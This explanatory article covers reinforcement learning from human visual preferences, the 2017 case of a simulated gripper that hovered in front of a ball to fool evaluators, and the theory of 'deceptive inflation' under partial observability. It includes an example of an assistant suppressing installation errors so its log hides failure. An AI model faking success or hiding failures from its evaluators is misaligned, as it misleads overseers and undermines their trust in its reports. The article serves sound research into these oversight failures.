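# How policies learn to look successful to human evaluators when their reward is learned from visual preferences

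## How a reward is learned from people comparing video clips

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. Each result gets a numerical score, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy, the part of the machine that chooses actions, so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. In a video game, the reward can be the points, but for many other tasks nobody knows how to write the reward down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. A programmer would have to express "clean" as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple attempt will often produce a robot that scores well without doing what anyone wanted.

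The alternative is to let people judge the behaviour and have a second network learn the reward from their judgements, which is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as now one component of the training that makes a raw language model useful. Its weakness is that training rewards the policy for behaviour that looks good to the people judging, or to the network that imitates them, even when it isn't actually good. In the best-known example, from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot held its gripper between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly developed the method behind that robot, and RLHF still has the same basic parts.

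### Three processes at once

Reinforcement learning with large networks can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying a person to score every action would cost far too much. Christiano and colleagues instead had a person judge a small sample of the behaviour, and used those judgements to train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two pieces of behaviour the person would prefer. The reward model then scores all the behaviour, including the great majority that no person watches. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) puts the share that a person has to review at around 0.1%.

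Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the policy receives an observation of its environment at each time step and returns an action, the reward model predicts a reward for that observation and action, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the sum of the predicted rewards. In the second, software cuts short clips from the recorded behaviour and sends them in pairs to a person, the evaluator, who picks the better one. In the third, the training code repeatedly refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far. The evaluator's answers affect the policy only through the reward model's predictions, which change as new answers come in.

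People start comparing clips before the policy can do anything useful. In the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons used clips from an untrained policy with random parameters. The team kept asking for comparisons after that, but less often, at about half the rate once training had run twice as long. When they instead collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the policy moved on to situations that the early clips did not cover and performed poorly. In Pong, it sometimes settled into endless rallies.

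### From a choice to a score

The evaluator sees two clips and answers that the left is better, the right is better, they are tied, or they can't tell. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the software discards "can't tell" answers. The team asked for comparisons rather than numerical scores because they found that people compare more consistently than they score. In the robot tasks, a reward model fitted to comparisons also worked much better than one fitted to scores. In the Atari games, neither had a consistent advantage.

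A choice between two clips is not yet a reward. To connect them, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning the results of pairwise contests into ratings. Add up the predicted rewards over all the time steps of each clip and call the totals $R_1$ and $R_2$. The predicted probability that the evaluator prefers clip 1 is then

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

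The gap between two clips' total rewards gives the predicted chance that a person prefers the clip with the higher total. Equal totals give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three gives 95%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict the chance that one beats the other.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its weights so that these probabilities agree with the answers people actually gave. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all recorded comparisons:

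$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\, \mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1) \,\right]$$

Here $\mu_1$ is 1 if the evaluator chose clip 1, 0 if they chose clip 2, and one half for a tie, and $\mu_2 = 1 - \mu_1$. The loss is small when the reward model gave a high probability to the evaluator's choice.

Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total of 1.0 and clip B a total of 0.0, so it predicts a 73% probability that the evaluator will choose A. The evaluator chooses B. The loss on this comparison is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and a training step lowers A's total and raises B's, each in proportion to the 0.73 probability the model gave to A. With a step size of 0.5, A falls to 0.63 and B rises to 0.37. The predicted probability of B rises from 27% to 43%, and the loss falls to 0.84. If the evaluator had chosen A, the same step size would have raised A's total and lowered B's by only 0.13.

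In a real network, the step changes the weights rather than the totals directly, so the scores of other clips that resemble A or B change too. A few hundred answers can therefore cover many hours of behaviour, but a wrong answer also affects the scores of similar clips.

The formula contains only the difference between the totals, so adding five points to both does not change its result. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that comparisons can therefore identify only differences in reward. Christiano and colleagues had to set the scale themselves, by adjusting the predictions to have an average of zero and a constant spread. A high score means only that a piece of behaviour beats the alternatives, and the policy may still not have done the task. The formula is still widely used for language models, and *RENEW* (2026) uses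 it to correct learned simulations of the world.

### Random answers and the choice of questions

People misclick and lose concentration, and they do so even when one clip is plainly better. The bare formula has no room for this, because it drives the probability of a wrong answer towards zero as the gap between the totals grows. The team therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. The open-source library imitation, which implements the method, has this as a single line of code, and with the 2017 figure of 10% it comes to

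$$P' = 0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times P$$

The predicted probability now stays between 5% and 95%. If the totals differ by ten points and the evaluator picks the clip with the lower total, the loss is about 3 instead of the 10 the uncorrected formula would give, so a single mistake affects the reward model much less. But the correction only accounts for mistakes that are equally likely to favor either clip. If an evaluator consistently prefers the worse clip because it looks better from the camera's angle, the reward model will fit those answers like any others.

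The team also trained several reward models, three in most experiments. Each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons, in which some comparisons appear twice and others not at all, and the policy's reward was the average of their rescaled predictions. The software also used this ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show evaluators. It drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each reward model predict the evaluator's answer, and sent out the pairs on which the predictions varied most. For example, a pair is worth asking about if the three models put the chance that the evaluator prefers the left clip at 90%, 50% and 10%, but it probably won't be sent out if all three put that chance at 70%.

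Christiano and colleagues call this way of choosing pairs a crude approximation, and they found that in some tasks it led to worse performance than choosing pairs at random. It also does not identify evaluators' mistakes, because disagreement between the three networks indicates only uncertainty about what the evaluator would answer. Where people consistently misjudge what a clip shows, the networks will tend to agree on the mistaken answer, and the software will be unlikely to ask about similar clips again.

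### What reached the evaluator and what reached the network

Evaluators took 3 to 5 seconds to answer on average, and a whole experiment used between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. The team taught a simulated one-legged robot named Hopper to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took the evaluator less than an hour. In that time, OpenAI reports, the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. The team estimated that 5,000 Atari comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, more than the $25 for computing.

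| | Simulated robot tasks | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons by people | 700 | 5,500 |
| Clip length | 1.5 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Evaluator's view | rendered video of the robot | video of the game |
| Reward model's input | numbers from the simulator | four successive frames, 84 × 84 pixels each |
| Reward model | two layers of 64 units | four convolutional layers, then a layer of 64 units |

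In the robot tasks, the human evaluator watched video clips, while the reward model received only the simulator's observation and the policy's action. Christiano and colleagues do not list these inputs, but their appendix describes the original reward functions as simple polynomials of the "input features", which would make no sense if the inputs were pixels. In Hopper, the observation consists of the positions and velocities of the body parts, and the action consists of the torques (turning forces) at three hinges, according to the documentation of Gymnasium, the maintained successor to the toolkit that the team used. The installation notes for *rl-teacher*, a public implementation of the method, also fit this account, because users whose server has no display must set up a virtual one to render the clips that people label.

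The standard versions of the tasks penalise large torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because a human supervisor cannot see torques directly and so would not be judging by them. This is sensible for a benchmark, since otherwise the policy would lose points for something no evaluator could have taught it. But the same holds for anything else the evaluator cannot see, whether because of the camera angle, the length of the clip or some other limit on what they are shown. The comparisons carry information about a hidden quantity only to the extent that it correlates with something visible, so a robot that strained its joints but still moved well on screen would lose no reward.

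The written instructions also required evaluators to judge only by events they saw in the clip. In the pendulum task, the pendulum often drifted off the side of the screen, and the instructions ranked a visible pendulum that had not fallen above one the evaluator could not see. It is hard to think of better advice for judging a clip a second and a half long, but it meant that keeping the pendulum on screen earned some reward.

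In the Atari games, the person and the network had much more similar information, since both had the picture. In these games, the team blacked out the on-screen score so that the network could not simply learn to read it.

### Where the errors enter

The true return of a piece of behaviour is how good it is by the standard the evaluator would apply with full information. The perceived return is how good the evaluator believes it is, given what they saw. Evaluator error is the gap between the two. Reward-model error is the gap between the reward model's score and what the evaluator would say of the same behaviour. More comparisons will usually reduce reward-model error, but they do not reduce evaluator error if every new answer repeats the old mistake. In that case, a reward model that fits the answers better will reproduce the mistake more closely.

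One of the 2017 experiments partly separates the effects of human misjudgement from other causes of poor performance. Christiano and colleagues replaced the human evaluator with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher reward under the task's own scoring. In Space Invaders and Breakout, the resulting policy still never matched one trained on the real reward, so the shortfall must come from the reward model or the policy's training. With human evaluators, results on most of the games were similar to the program's or slightly worse, and often about equal to what the program achieved with 40% fewer comparisons. Christiano and colleagues suggest that labelling mistakes, inconsistency between evaluators and their uneven pace of work may explain the difference. In Qbert, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game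 are confusing to judge.

I would not put much weight on the size of these differences, as each human result is a single run.

People also apply a slightly different standard from the task's own scoring. In one robot task, Ant, evaluators had instructions to prioritize standing upright, and training on their answers worked clearly better than training on the program's answers.

In an early survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) similarly divide the method's problems into those of the human feedback, the reward model and the policy. They class misled evaluators as a feedback problem and exploitation of a flawed reward model as a reward model problem. Policy problems include failures that can occur even when the learned reward accurately reflects people's judgements.

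Training the policy makes even occasional errors of either kind dangerous, because the training algorithm favours whatever scores highly, regardless of why. Behaviour becomes more frequent whether the evaluator overrates it or only the reward model does. Leike and colleagues saw errors by the reward model mislead the policy when human feedback stopped early in training. The policy kept exploring, the reward model had to estimate rewards for situations that nobody had judged, and the policy learned the wrong behaviour where those estimates were too high.

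## The 2017 simulated grasping case

Almost everything known about the grasping robot comes from three sentences and an animation. Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray published them on 13 June 2017 in OpenAI's post about the new method. They write only that the robot put its manipulator between the camera and the object instead of grasping it, and that they then added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

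They offer the case as their only example of policies that "trick the evaluators", which they write can happen in "some domains". Training could produce the same result without any intent to trick anyone. Just before this, they warn that people who don't understand a task well may give less helpful feedback. That doesn't seem to have been the problem here, because picking something up is a familiar task, and the evaluators could have understood it perfectly and still misread the picture.

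Leike and colleagues do not mention the grasping robot in DeepMind's post, published a day earlier. They write that a human can spot and correct any undesired behaviour, because people keep giving feedback as the policy learns. The claim fits the endless rallies in Pong, since anyone watching would notice that nobody was scoring, but further comparisons would not have helped with the gripper if every clip came from the same camera and looked like a grasp.

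OpenAI's remedy suggests the researchers thought the evaluators were making the mistake and the reward model was faithfully learning it, since the only change they report is adding white lines to the picture. The improvement doesn't prove them right, though. If the reward model worked from images, the lines also changed its input, which could explain some of the improvement.

### What nobody has reported

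Christiano and colleagues trained policies on eight simulated robot tasks, none of which involves grasping. In five tasks the robot has to move to the right, though in one of these, Ant, it has to stand upright first. Two tasks involve balancing pendulums. In the last, Reacher, a robot arm has to bring a green dot close to a red one.

Reacher is the task most like grasping, but its arm moves only in a flat plane. All the other robots except Ant also move only in a plane, and a camera facing that plane shows nearly everything about their position. The good results on these tasks are therefore weak evidence that people can judge depth from short clips.

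The team also trained policies on three behaviours that had no reward function: Hopper's backflip, a two-legged robot running on one leg (800 comparisons) and a car in the game Enduro keeping level with other cars (about 1,300). The researchers gave the feedback for these behaviours themselves, whereas contractors judged most of the standard tasks. Grasping would fit on this list but isn't included, and it is unclear which group judged the gripper. If the researchers did, the false grasp misled people who knew exactly how the system worked.

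Neither OpenAI's post nor the paper gives any of the following for the grasping run:

- the number of comparisons, or the length of the clips
- how many of the evaluators' judgements were wrong
- what information the reward model received
- how often the robot really grasped the object, before or after the white lines
- whether the false grasp appeared in one training run or in several

It is tempting to fill these gaps from the paper's other robot tasks, but nothing confirms that the grasping run used the same settings.

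The most important missing detail is what input the reward model received. If it received numbers from the simulator, as in the other robot tasks, and these included the positions of the gripper and the object, it had the information to tell a real grasp from a false one. In that case, it learned to reward the false one because the evaluators favored it in their answers. If it received images from the evaluators' camera, it had the same limited view as they did.

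Amodei, Christiano and Ray use the same animation to illustrate the false grasp and to show the white lines meant to prevent it, which is odd. They may have replayed the old behaviour with the lines added, or the policy may have kept behaving this way for a while after the lines went in. They write that the lines "addressed this particular problem", but not whether the robot ever learned to grasp anything.

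No fuller account by the three researchers has surfaced, though one of them may have described the run in a talk or an interview. The blogger jefftk (2017) spoke to Amodei about three weeks after the announcement, and the resulting summary, *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, covers the comparisons of video clips but not the gripper. OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback*, which announced the public rl-teacher code, does not mention it either.

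### How half a metre disappears

A camera flattens three dimensions into two. In the simplest model, the pinhole camera, an object's position in the image is

$$\text{position in image} = \frac{\text{offset from the camera's axis}}{\text{depth}}$$

The axis is the line the camera points along, and depth is the distance along that line. The formula applies separately to the sideways and vertical offsets. A real camera multiplies the result by a constant, which makes no difference here because the constant is the same for every object.

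Suppose a ball lies on a table 0.60 m below the camera, which points straight ahead. The numbers in this example are invented, since OpenAI published no measurements of the scene.

| | Offset to the side | Offset below the axis | Depth | Position in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.20 m | 0.60 m | 2.0 m | 0.10 across, 0.30 down |
| Gripper | 0.15 m | 0.45 m | 1.5 m | 0.10 across, 0.30 down |

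The gripper is half a metre too close to the camera and 15 cm above the table, but in the image it appears exactly where the ball is.

The same holds for every point on the straight line from the camera to the ball. The policy can therefore appear to grasp the ball by holding the gripper anywhere along a long stretch of that line, whereas actually grasping it requires moving the gripper to one small region and closing the fingers at the right moment. Random exploration will usually produce an apparent grasp much sooner than a real one, which may be why the policy learned to fake it, though OpenAI's researchers don't discuss this.

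### What could have revealed the gap

A picture still contains some depth cues, such as the apparent size of objects. At 1.5 m from the camera, the gripper looks a third larger than at 2.0 m, but evaluators can only notice this if they know how large it should look. If a clip begins with the gripper already in place, they have nothing to compare it with.

Another depth cue is occlusion, meaning that near objects hide parts of distant ones. In the example, the gripper covers part of the ball and the ball never covers the gripper. A real grasp might hide a finger behind the ball, but it could also leave the fingers in front if the hand reaches in from the camera's side. Occlusion also shows only which object is nearer, so the picture can look much the same whether the gripper is one centimetre in front of the ball or fifty.

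Shadows would be more informative. With a lamp directly overhead, the gripper's shadow would fall on the table at a depth of 1.5 m and appear 0.40 down in the image, while the ball is at 0.30. That gap is nearly three times the on-screen width of a 7 cm ball. Whether this helped depends on how the software lit the scene and whether evaluators looked at the table when their task was to watch the gripper.

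Motion is probably the best cue a single camera can provide about whether the gripper is holding the ball. When the gripper rises, the ball rises with it only if it is held. But a 1.5-second clip may not include any lifting, and a policy that has learned to keep the gripper still in front of the ball will rarely produce this cue.

A second view would reveal the gap between the gripper and the ball. If the camera moves 0.30 m to the right, the ball appears at −0.05 and the gripper at −0.10, about one and a half ball widths apart. Someone standing in a real room could see this gap by moving their head, and could see some of it without moving because their two eyes view the scene from slightly different places. On a flat screen, both eyes receive the same picture.

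The white lines added depth information without another camera. Amodei, Christiano and Ray do not explain where the lines ran or how evaluators were meant to read them. A vertical line from the gripper down to the table would work. In the example, it would meet the table at the same place as the shadow, well short of the ball. A grid on the table could also help if evaluators could tell which square the gripper was above.

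Lines like these would only help evaluators judge depth. A gripper that stops at the right depth, with its fingers around the ball but not touching it, could still appear to be grasping it.

### How the labelling task may have contributed

Christiano and colleagues reproduce the instructions their contractors received for the standard tasks. Nobody has reported whether the grasping run's evaluators used the same instructions, so the discussion below considers the effect such instructions would have had.

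Contractors had to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and judge only what they saw. The second rule guards against guesses about what happened before or after the clip, but not against a false grasp, because an evaluator who mistakes an overlap in the image for a grasp will believe they saw one.

Evaluators who noticed the ambiguous depth could have clicked "can't tell", but those who didn't notice had no reason to. The software discards "can't tell" answers, which filters out doubtful judgements but not confident mistakes. A high rate of these answers might have alerted the researchers to a problem with the view, but they published no counts.

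Unlike the robot instructions, the Atari instructions asked contractors to keep "can't tell" answers to a minimum. They also required contractors to play each game for five minutes before judging it, because it is often hard to tell from short clips what a game is about. The robot instructions offered no similar preparation, such as a chance to operate the robot or view the scene from other angles. Such preparation hardly matters for judging a robot running to the right, but with a gripper it might have been enough to make people doubt what the clips appeared to show.

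People needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, while for longer clips the time they took grew in proportion to the length. The team chose roughly the shortest clips for which viewing time was still proportional to length. This is a sensible way to save labour when evaluating running, since any second and a half of running looks much like the next. A grasp takes longer to verify, because the evaluator needs to see the fingers close and the object move with them.

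Using comparisons may have mattered even more. Early in training, neither clip in a pair is likely to show a grasp, so a reasonable evaluator will pick the one in which the gripper gets closer to the object in the image. Suppose one clip shows the gripper from the example, half a metre in front of the ball, and the other shows a gripper at the correct depth but 10 cm to one side. The first appears to touch the ball, while the second appears about one and a half ball widths away. The evaluator prefers the first, although that gripper is five times as far from the ball.

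Answers like this could have trained the policy to move towards the line between camera and ball before any evaluator believed they had seen a grasp. Whether this happened in 2017 is unknown, but if it did, the evaluators needed only to misjudge distances, which is a much easier mistake than seeing a grasp that isn't there.

### What later retellings add

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. It says that evaluators watching a video "sometimes" believed the hand was grasping the ball when it was only in front of it. The ball and the hand may come from the animation in OpenAI's post, and the simulated setting can be inferred from the rest of the post, which reports results only for simulated robots and Atari games. But OpenAI published nothing on how often evaluators made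 this mistake, so "sometimes" is a plausible guess.

Lang's forum post on related work, *When Your AIs Deceive You*, adds that the evaluator saw the robot from only one angle and could not distinguish a real grasp from a hand moving in front of the ball. A single angle fits OpenAI's wording, which mentions "the camera". But "could not" is probably too strong, because the researchers tried to solve the problem with lines in the scene, which can only work if a single view can show the missing information.

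The most recent retelling, *AI Finds A Way* (2026), describes a claw hand and a person who looked at a screen to judge whether the robot was holding the object. It lists grasping among the team's chosen domains, although the published experiments include no grasping task. The yes-or-no judgement would also differ from the published method, in which evaluators compared two clips. If that detail is accurate, the evaluators must have believed they were seeing a grasp, which makes a gradual drift caused by misjudged distances much less likely. The detail may just be a simplification, but if it came from someone who worked on the run, it would be the first new evidence about the case since 2017.

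## How a mistaken human judgement becomes the training target

OpenAI published too little to settle what misled the grasping robot's evaluators. However, Leon Lang, Davis Foote and colleagues worked out mathematically what a policy will learn if its evaluators see only part of what happens. Their 2024 conference paper, *When Your AIs Deceive You*, which has the same title as Lang's forum post, drops only the standard theory's assumption that evaluators see everything.

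### What the evaluator sees and believes

The theory describes the world as a series of states. Each state contains everything about one moment, including how far the gripper is from the camera, and has a reward. The true return of a piece of behaviour, written $G$, is the sum of its states' rewards. The policy has access to the full state, but the evaluator receives only an observation, such as a camera image, and two different states can produce the same observation.

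The evaluator then forms a belief about what happened. Lang and colleagues write these beliefs as a table of probabilities, the belief matrix $B$, with a row for each possible observation and a column for each possible event. Each entry is the probability the evaluator gives to that event after seeing that observation. The probabilities in a row add up to 1, but they don't have to be sensible.

Suppose a grasping clip can end in three ways. The gripper grasps the object, which is worth 1, or it hovers in front of the object or misses it, which are both worth 0. Grasping and hovering look identical on screen, and an evaluator who sees that picture believes it shows a grasp with probability $q$. A miss is plain to see. The belief matrix is then:

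| What the evaluator sees | Real grasp | Hover | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper over the object | $q$ | $1-q$ | 0 |
| Gripper beside the object | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The evaluator judges a clip by the average return of everything that might have happened, weighted by these beliefs:

$$G_{\text{obs}} = \sum_{\text{events}} B(\text{event} \mid \text{picture}) \times G(\text{event})$$

This is the perceived return. For the picture with the gripper over the object, it is $q \times 1 + (1-q) \times 0 = q$. A real grasp has a true return of 1 and hovering has a true return of 0, but both have a perceived return of $q$.

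### Why more comparisons do not correct the mistake

The evaluator still chooses between clips according to the Bradley–Terry formula, but uses perceived returns instead of true ones. If $q$ is 0.8, an evaluator comparing a hovering clip with a visible miss will prefer the hovering clip 69% of the time.

Training uses the formula in reverse, inferring returns from preference percentages. The standard method assumes that evaluators saw everything, so it treats a 69% preference for hovering over missing as a true difference of 0.8 in return. If the evaluators had known that the gripper held nothing, the figure would have been 50%, which implies no difference. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimate of 69% more precise but doesn't correct this error.

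Lang and colleagues prove the general result for cases where the same state always produces the same observation. With unlimited comparisons, the learned return equals the perceived return plus a constant that doesn't affect which policy scores best. The best-scoring policy is therefore the one with the highest average perceived return, $J_{\text{obs}}$, whatever its average true return, $J$. They argue that the same problem affects direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

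### Why hovering beats trying

The robot can now choose between two policies: hovering every time, or attempting a grasp, which succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise visibly misses.

| Policy | True return | Perceived return | With $s = 0.6$ and $q = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | 0 | $q$ | true 0, perceived 0.80 |
| Attempt a grasp | $s$ | $s \times q$ | true 0.60, perceived 0.48 |

Hovering wins whenever $s$ is below 1, because it always produces the good picture and an honest attempt sometimes fails in plain view.

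A more sceptical evaluator doesn't make attempting score higher than hovering. If they give only a 10% chance that the picture shows a grasp, hovering earns 0.10 and attempting earns 0.06. Doubt lowers both scores by the same factor, so hovering stays ahead until $q = 0$, where both earn zero. An evaluator whose doubts are exactly right doesn't help either. Suppose half of all such pictures show a grasp, and the evaluator knows this. Nobody could judge a single clip any better, but hovering still earns 0.50 and attempting earns 0.30.

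An example in the appendix of *When Your AIs Deceive You* has the same structure, with abstract actions instead of a robot, and leads to the stronger conclusion that no way of answering the comparisons would produce the right policy. In the robot's terms, a successful grasp and a hover that looks like one must get the same answers, so they end up with the same learned score. The policy hovers if that score is higher than the score for a miss, and misses on purpose if it is lower. Attempting a grasp sometimes succeeds and sometimes misses, so its average score can never be higher than both.

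Only a change in what the evaluator sees can stop hovering and grasping from earning the same reward. If researchers add a depth cue, as OpenAI did with its white lines, evaluators might recognise 95% of real grasps and mistake hovering for a grasp less often than that. If 60% of grasp attempts succeed ($s = 0.6$), attempting earns 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, so it earns more than hovering only if evaluators mistake hovering for a grasp less than 57% of the time.

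That standard is easy to meet, since the cue could fail on half of all hovering clips and still be good enough. But the standard is stricter when the robot is less skilled. If a policy succeeds in one attempt out of ten, hovering must fool evaluators less than 9.5% of the time. A fairly good cue may therefore be too weak early in training, when real grasps are rare. If hovering earns more reward than trying to grasp at that stage, the policy will make fewer attempts and may never get the practice that would raise its success rate.

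The share of hovering clips that fool people also varies with position, and training favours the positions that earn the most reward. The threshold therefore applies to the most convincing position the policy can reliably reach, and a test on typical hovering clips could overstate how well the cue works.

### Two kinds of error and one theorem

The gripper is a single case. To say something about all of them, Lang and colleagues divide evaluator error into two parts:

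$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G) \qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

The first is overestimation error, and the second is underestimation error. A bar over either symbol means its average over everything a policy does. In the gripper example with $s = 0.6$ and $q = 0.8$, hovering has an average overestimation of 0.80. Attempting has no overestimation but an average underestimation of 0.12, because the evaluator also doubts the real grasps.

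The paper defines two terms by comparing a policy with a reference policy, which it takes to be the truly best one. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation and its average perceived return are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation and its average true return are both lower, so it gives the evaluator a more accurate picture but does worse work. Scott Emmons, a co-author of the paper, illustrates overjustification with a child who has to clean the house. The child carries the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents can see the work, although this takes longer and gets in the way of the television.

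According to Theorem 4.5, the paper's main result, a policy that maximizes perceived return but not true return must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that maximizes true return but not perceived return. The theorem assumes that the same state always produces the same observation.

The proof is short. At most one of the two errors can be above zero for any piece of behaviour, so overestimation minus underestimation always equals perceived return minus true return. The same is true on average for any policy $\pi$:

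$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

The trained policy looks better than the reference policy but is actually worse, so its $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher and its $J$ is lower. The difference $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is therefore larger for the trained policy. Since this difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, overestimation must have gone up or underestimation must have gone down.

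The theorem does not show how large the errors will be. Its second label, overjustification, can also mislead. Hovering meets both definitions because it raises overestimation from 0 to 0.80 and lowers underestimation from 0.12 to 0. But underestimation falls only because the policy never grasps anything, so there are no real grasps to undervalue. The same thing happens in one of the paper's tests, where a policy that skips an installation counts as overjustifying although it gives no one any information.

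A better illustration of overjustification is the paper's example of a software assistant. It installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The evaluator reads only a log. With one extra command the assistant can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves the same log as no attempt at all, and evaluators dislike a hidden failure slightly more than an open one (it subtracts 6). These are the average returns in two of the situations that the team tested, worked out from their formulas:

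| | Stop after the drivers | Try, errors shown | Try, errors hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CUDA installs 50% of the time; evaluator 50% sure that silence hides a failure** | | | |
| True return | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Perceived return | −2.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| **CUDA installs 10% of the time; evaluator 90% sure** | | | |
| True return | 1.0 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| Perceived return | −4.4 | −2.5 | −2.9 |

In the first situation, training selects the policy that hides errors. In the second, the best policy would stop after installing the drivers, but a suspicious evaluator would take the missing output as a sign of a hidden failure. Training instead selects a policy that attempts an installation with a 90% chance of failure, because the log will show the failure.

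The evaluator's level of suspicion matters here, unlike in the gripper example. In the first situation, hiding errors stops increasing the policy's reward once the evaluator is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. Emmons and his co-authors discussed choosing beliefs strategically, for instance by making evaluators more suspicious than the evidence warrants. That would work in this case, but if CUDA installs less than a third of the time, no level of suspicion leads to the best policy.

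### Whether to call it deception

Lang and colleagues take their definition of deception from a survey by Park and colleagues, which defines it as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. They represent the false beliefs by the rise in overestimation, and what the policy gains from them by the rise in perceived return. The definition doesn't require intent, so hovering counts as deception if training selected it because it produced a false impression that earned reward, even if nothing in the policy represents the evaluator.

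Filan, in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, questioned several consequences of this definition, including that whether a policy counts as deceptive depends on how good the evaluator is at forming beliefs. Emmons gave the example of a robot that opens a refrigerator door in front of someone who, for some odd reason, concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. He replied that the definition makes most sense for trained policies, since training would favour opening the door only if it earned better feedback. This is a reasonable answer, but it adds a condition about training that isn't in the formula, which only compares two policies.

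Filan also worried about using the truly best policy as the reference. That policy might happen to tell people a great deal about what it is doing, and an ordinary policy that tells them less could then count as deceptive. Emmons said the team had considered letting users choose their own reference but decided it would be too easy to choose a bad one. He also doubted that the theorem would still hold with other references. The appendix suggests it might, because its central lemma covers any reference policy that is truly better than the trained policy but looks worse.

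Ward and colleagues, whose work the paper cites, use a narrower definition that requires intention. There is a practical reason to go further and reserve the word for systems that represent what the viewer believes: they would behave differently when conditions change. If someone moves the camera after training, a policy that has only learned to hold the gripper in a certain place will keep holding it there, and the gap will be visible from the new angle. A policy that represents what the viewer can see could move the gripper into the new line of sight. A better view therefore fixes the problem with the first policy, but the second may just find another way to mislead the viewer.

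The argument for the broad definition is that the evaluator is equally wrong in both cases, and researchers can measure overestimation without first determining what happens inside a neural network. The definition also draws attention to the training process, which rewards false impressions long before any system can plan them.

The narrower usage seems better for the 2017 robot. Nothing that OpenAI published suggests that the policy had any information about the camera or the people watching, and it could easily have found hovering by accident. Calling it deceptive implies a capacity that nobody has shown it had. "Deceptive inflation" is still useful as a technical term, since its definition refers only to returns and errors.

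### Crediting feedback to what the evaluator believed

If the mistake comes from the evaluator's beliefs, a training method with a record of those beliefs could correct for them. The simplest example Emmons gave Filan is a screen that swaps red and blue. An evaluator who seems to prefer blue really prefers red, and anyone who knows about the swap can interpret the answers correctly. Lang and Forré apply the same idea to the robot hand. If the evaluator approved of a clip because they believed the hand held the ball, training should credit holding the ball rather than whatever the hand was doing.

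The change to the method is small. The reward model still assigns a return to every possible sequence of events, but the training code multiplies these returns by $B$ before comparing them with the evaluator's choices. Training then looks for returns that would explain the choices of a person with the beliefs that $B$ represents.

Unfortunately, more than one set of returns may explain them. All three rows below fit the gripper example with $q = 0.8$:

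| | Real grasp | Hover | Miss | Perceived return of the ambiguous picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| First alternative | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Second alternative | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.8 |

People with any of these values would give identical answers, and a policy trained on either alternative would hover. Without further assumptions, no learning algorithm can determine which row is correct.

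Lang and colleagues call the remaining uncertainty the ambiguity and write it as $\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$. The kernel $\ker B$ contains every change to the returns that leaves all perceived returns the same. Here, that means taking 0.2 from a grasp and adding 0.8 to hovering, or any multiple of this. $\Gamma$ adds up the rewards of states, and $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$ contains every set of returns that such a sum can produce. Only changes in both sets are a problem, because the theory assumes that the true return is a sum of rewards. In longer tasks, this restriction can remove the ambiguity completely, since a state from a confusing clip may also appear in clips that the evaluator understands. In the gripper example it removes none of the ambiguity, because each outcome is a separate state.

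A depth cue would help here too, even if it weren't very good. Suppose the white lines split the ambiguous picture into two kinds, and evaluators are 90% sure of a grasp when they see the first and 40% sure when they see the second. If a grasp is worth $g$ and hovering is worth $h$, the perceived returns are $0.9g + 0.1h$ and $0.4g + 0.6h$. From the comparisons, researchers can learn that these equal 0.9 and 0.4, so the only solution is $g = 1$ and $h = 0$. Standard training needed a cue that kept hovering's score below 57%, whereas this method only needs evaluators' beliefs to differ between the two kinds of picture. Those beliefs can often be wrong, as long as the researchers know what they are. Emmons explained to Filan that the feedback cannot separate two outcomes if evaluators always believe in them in the same proportion.

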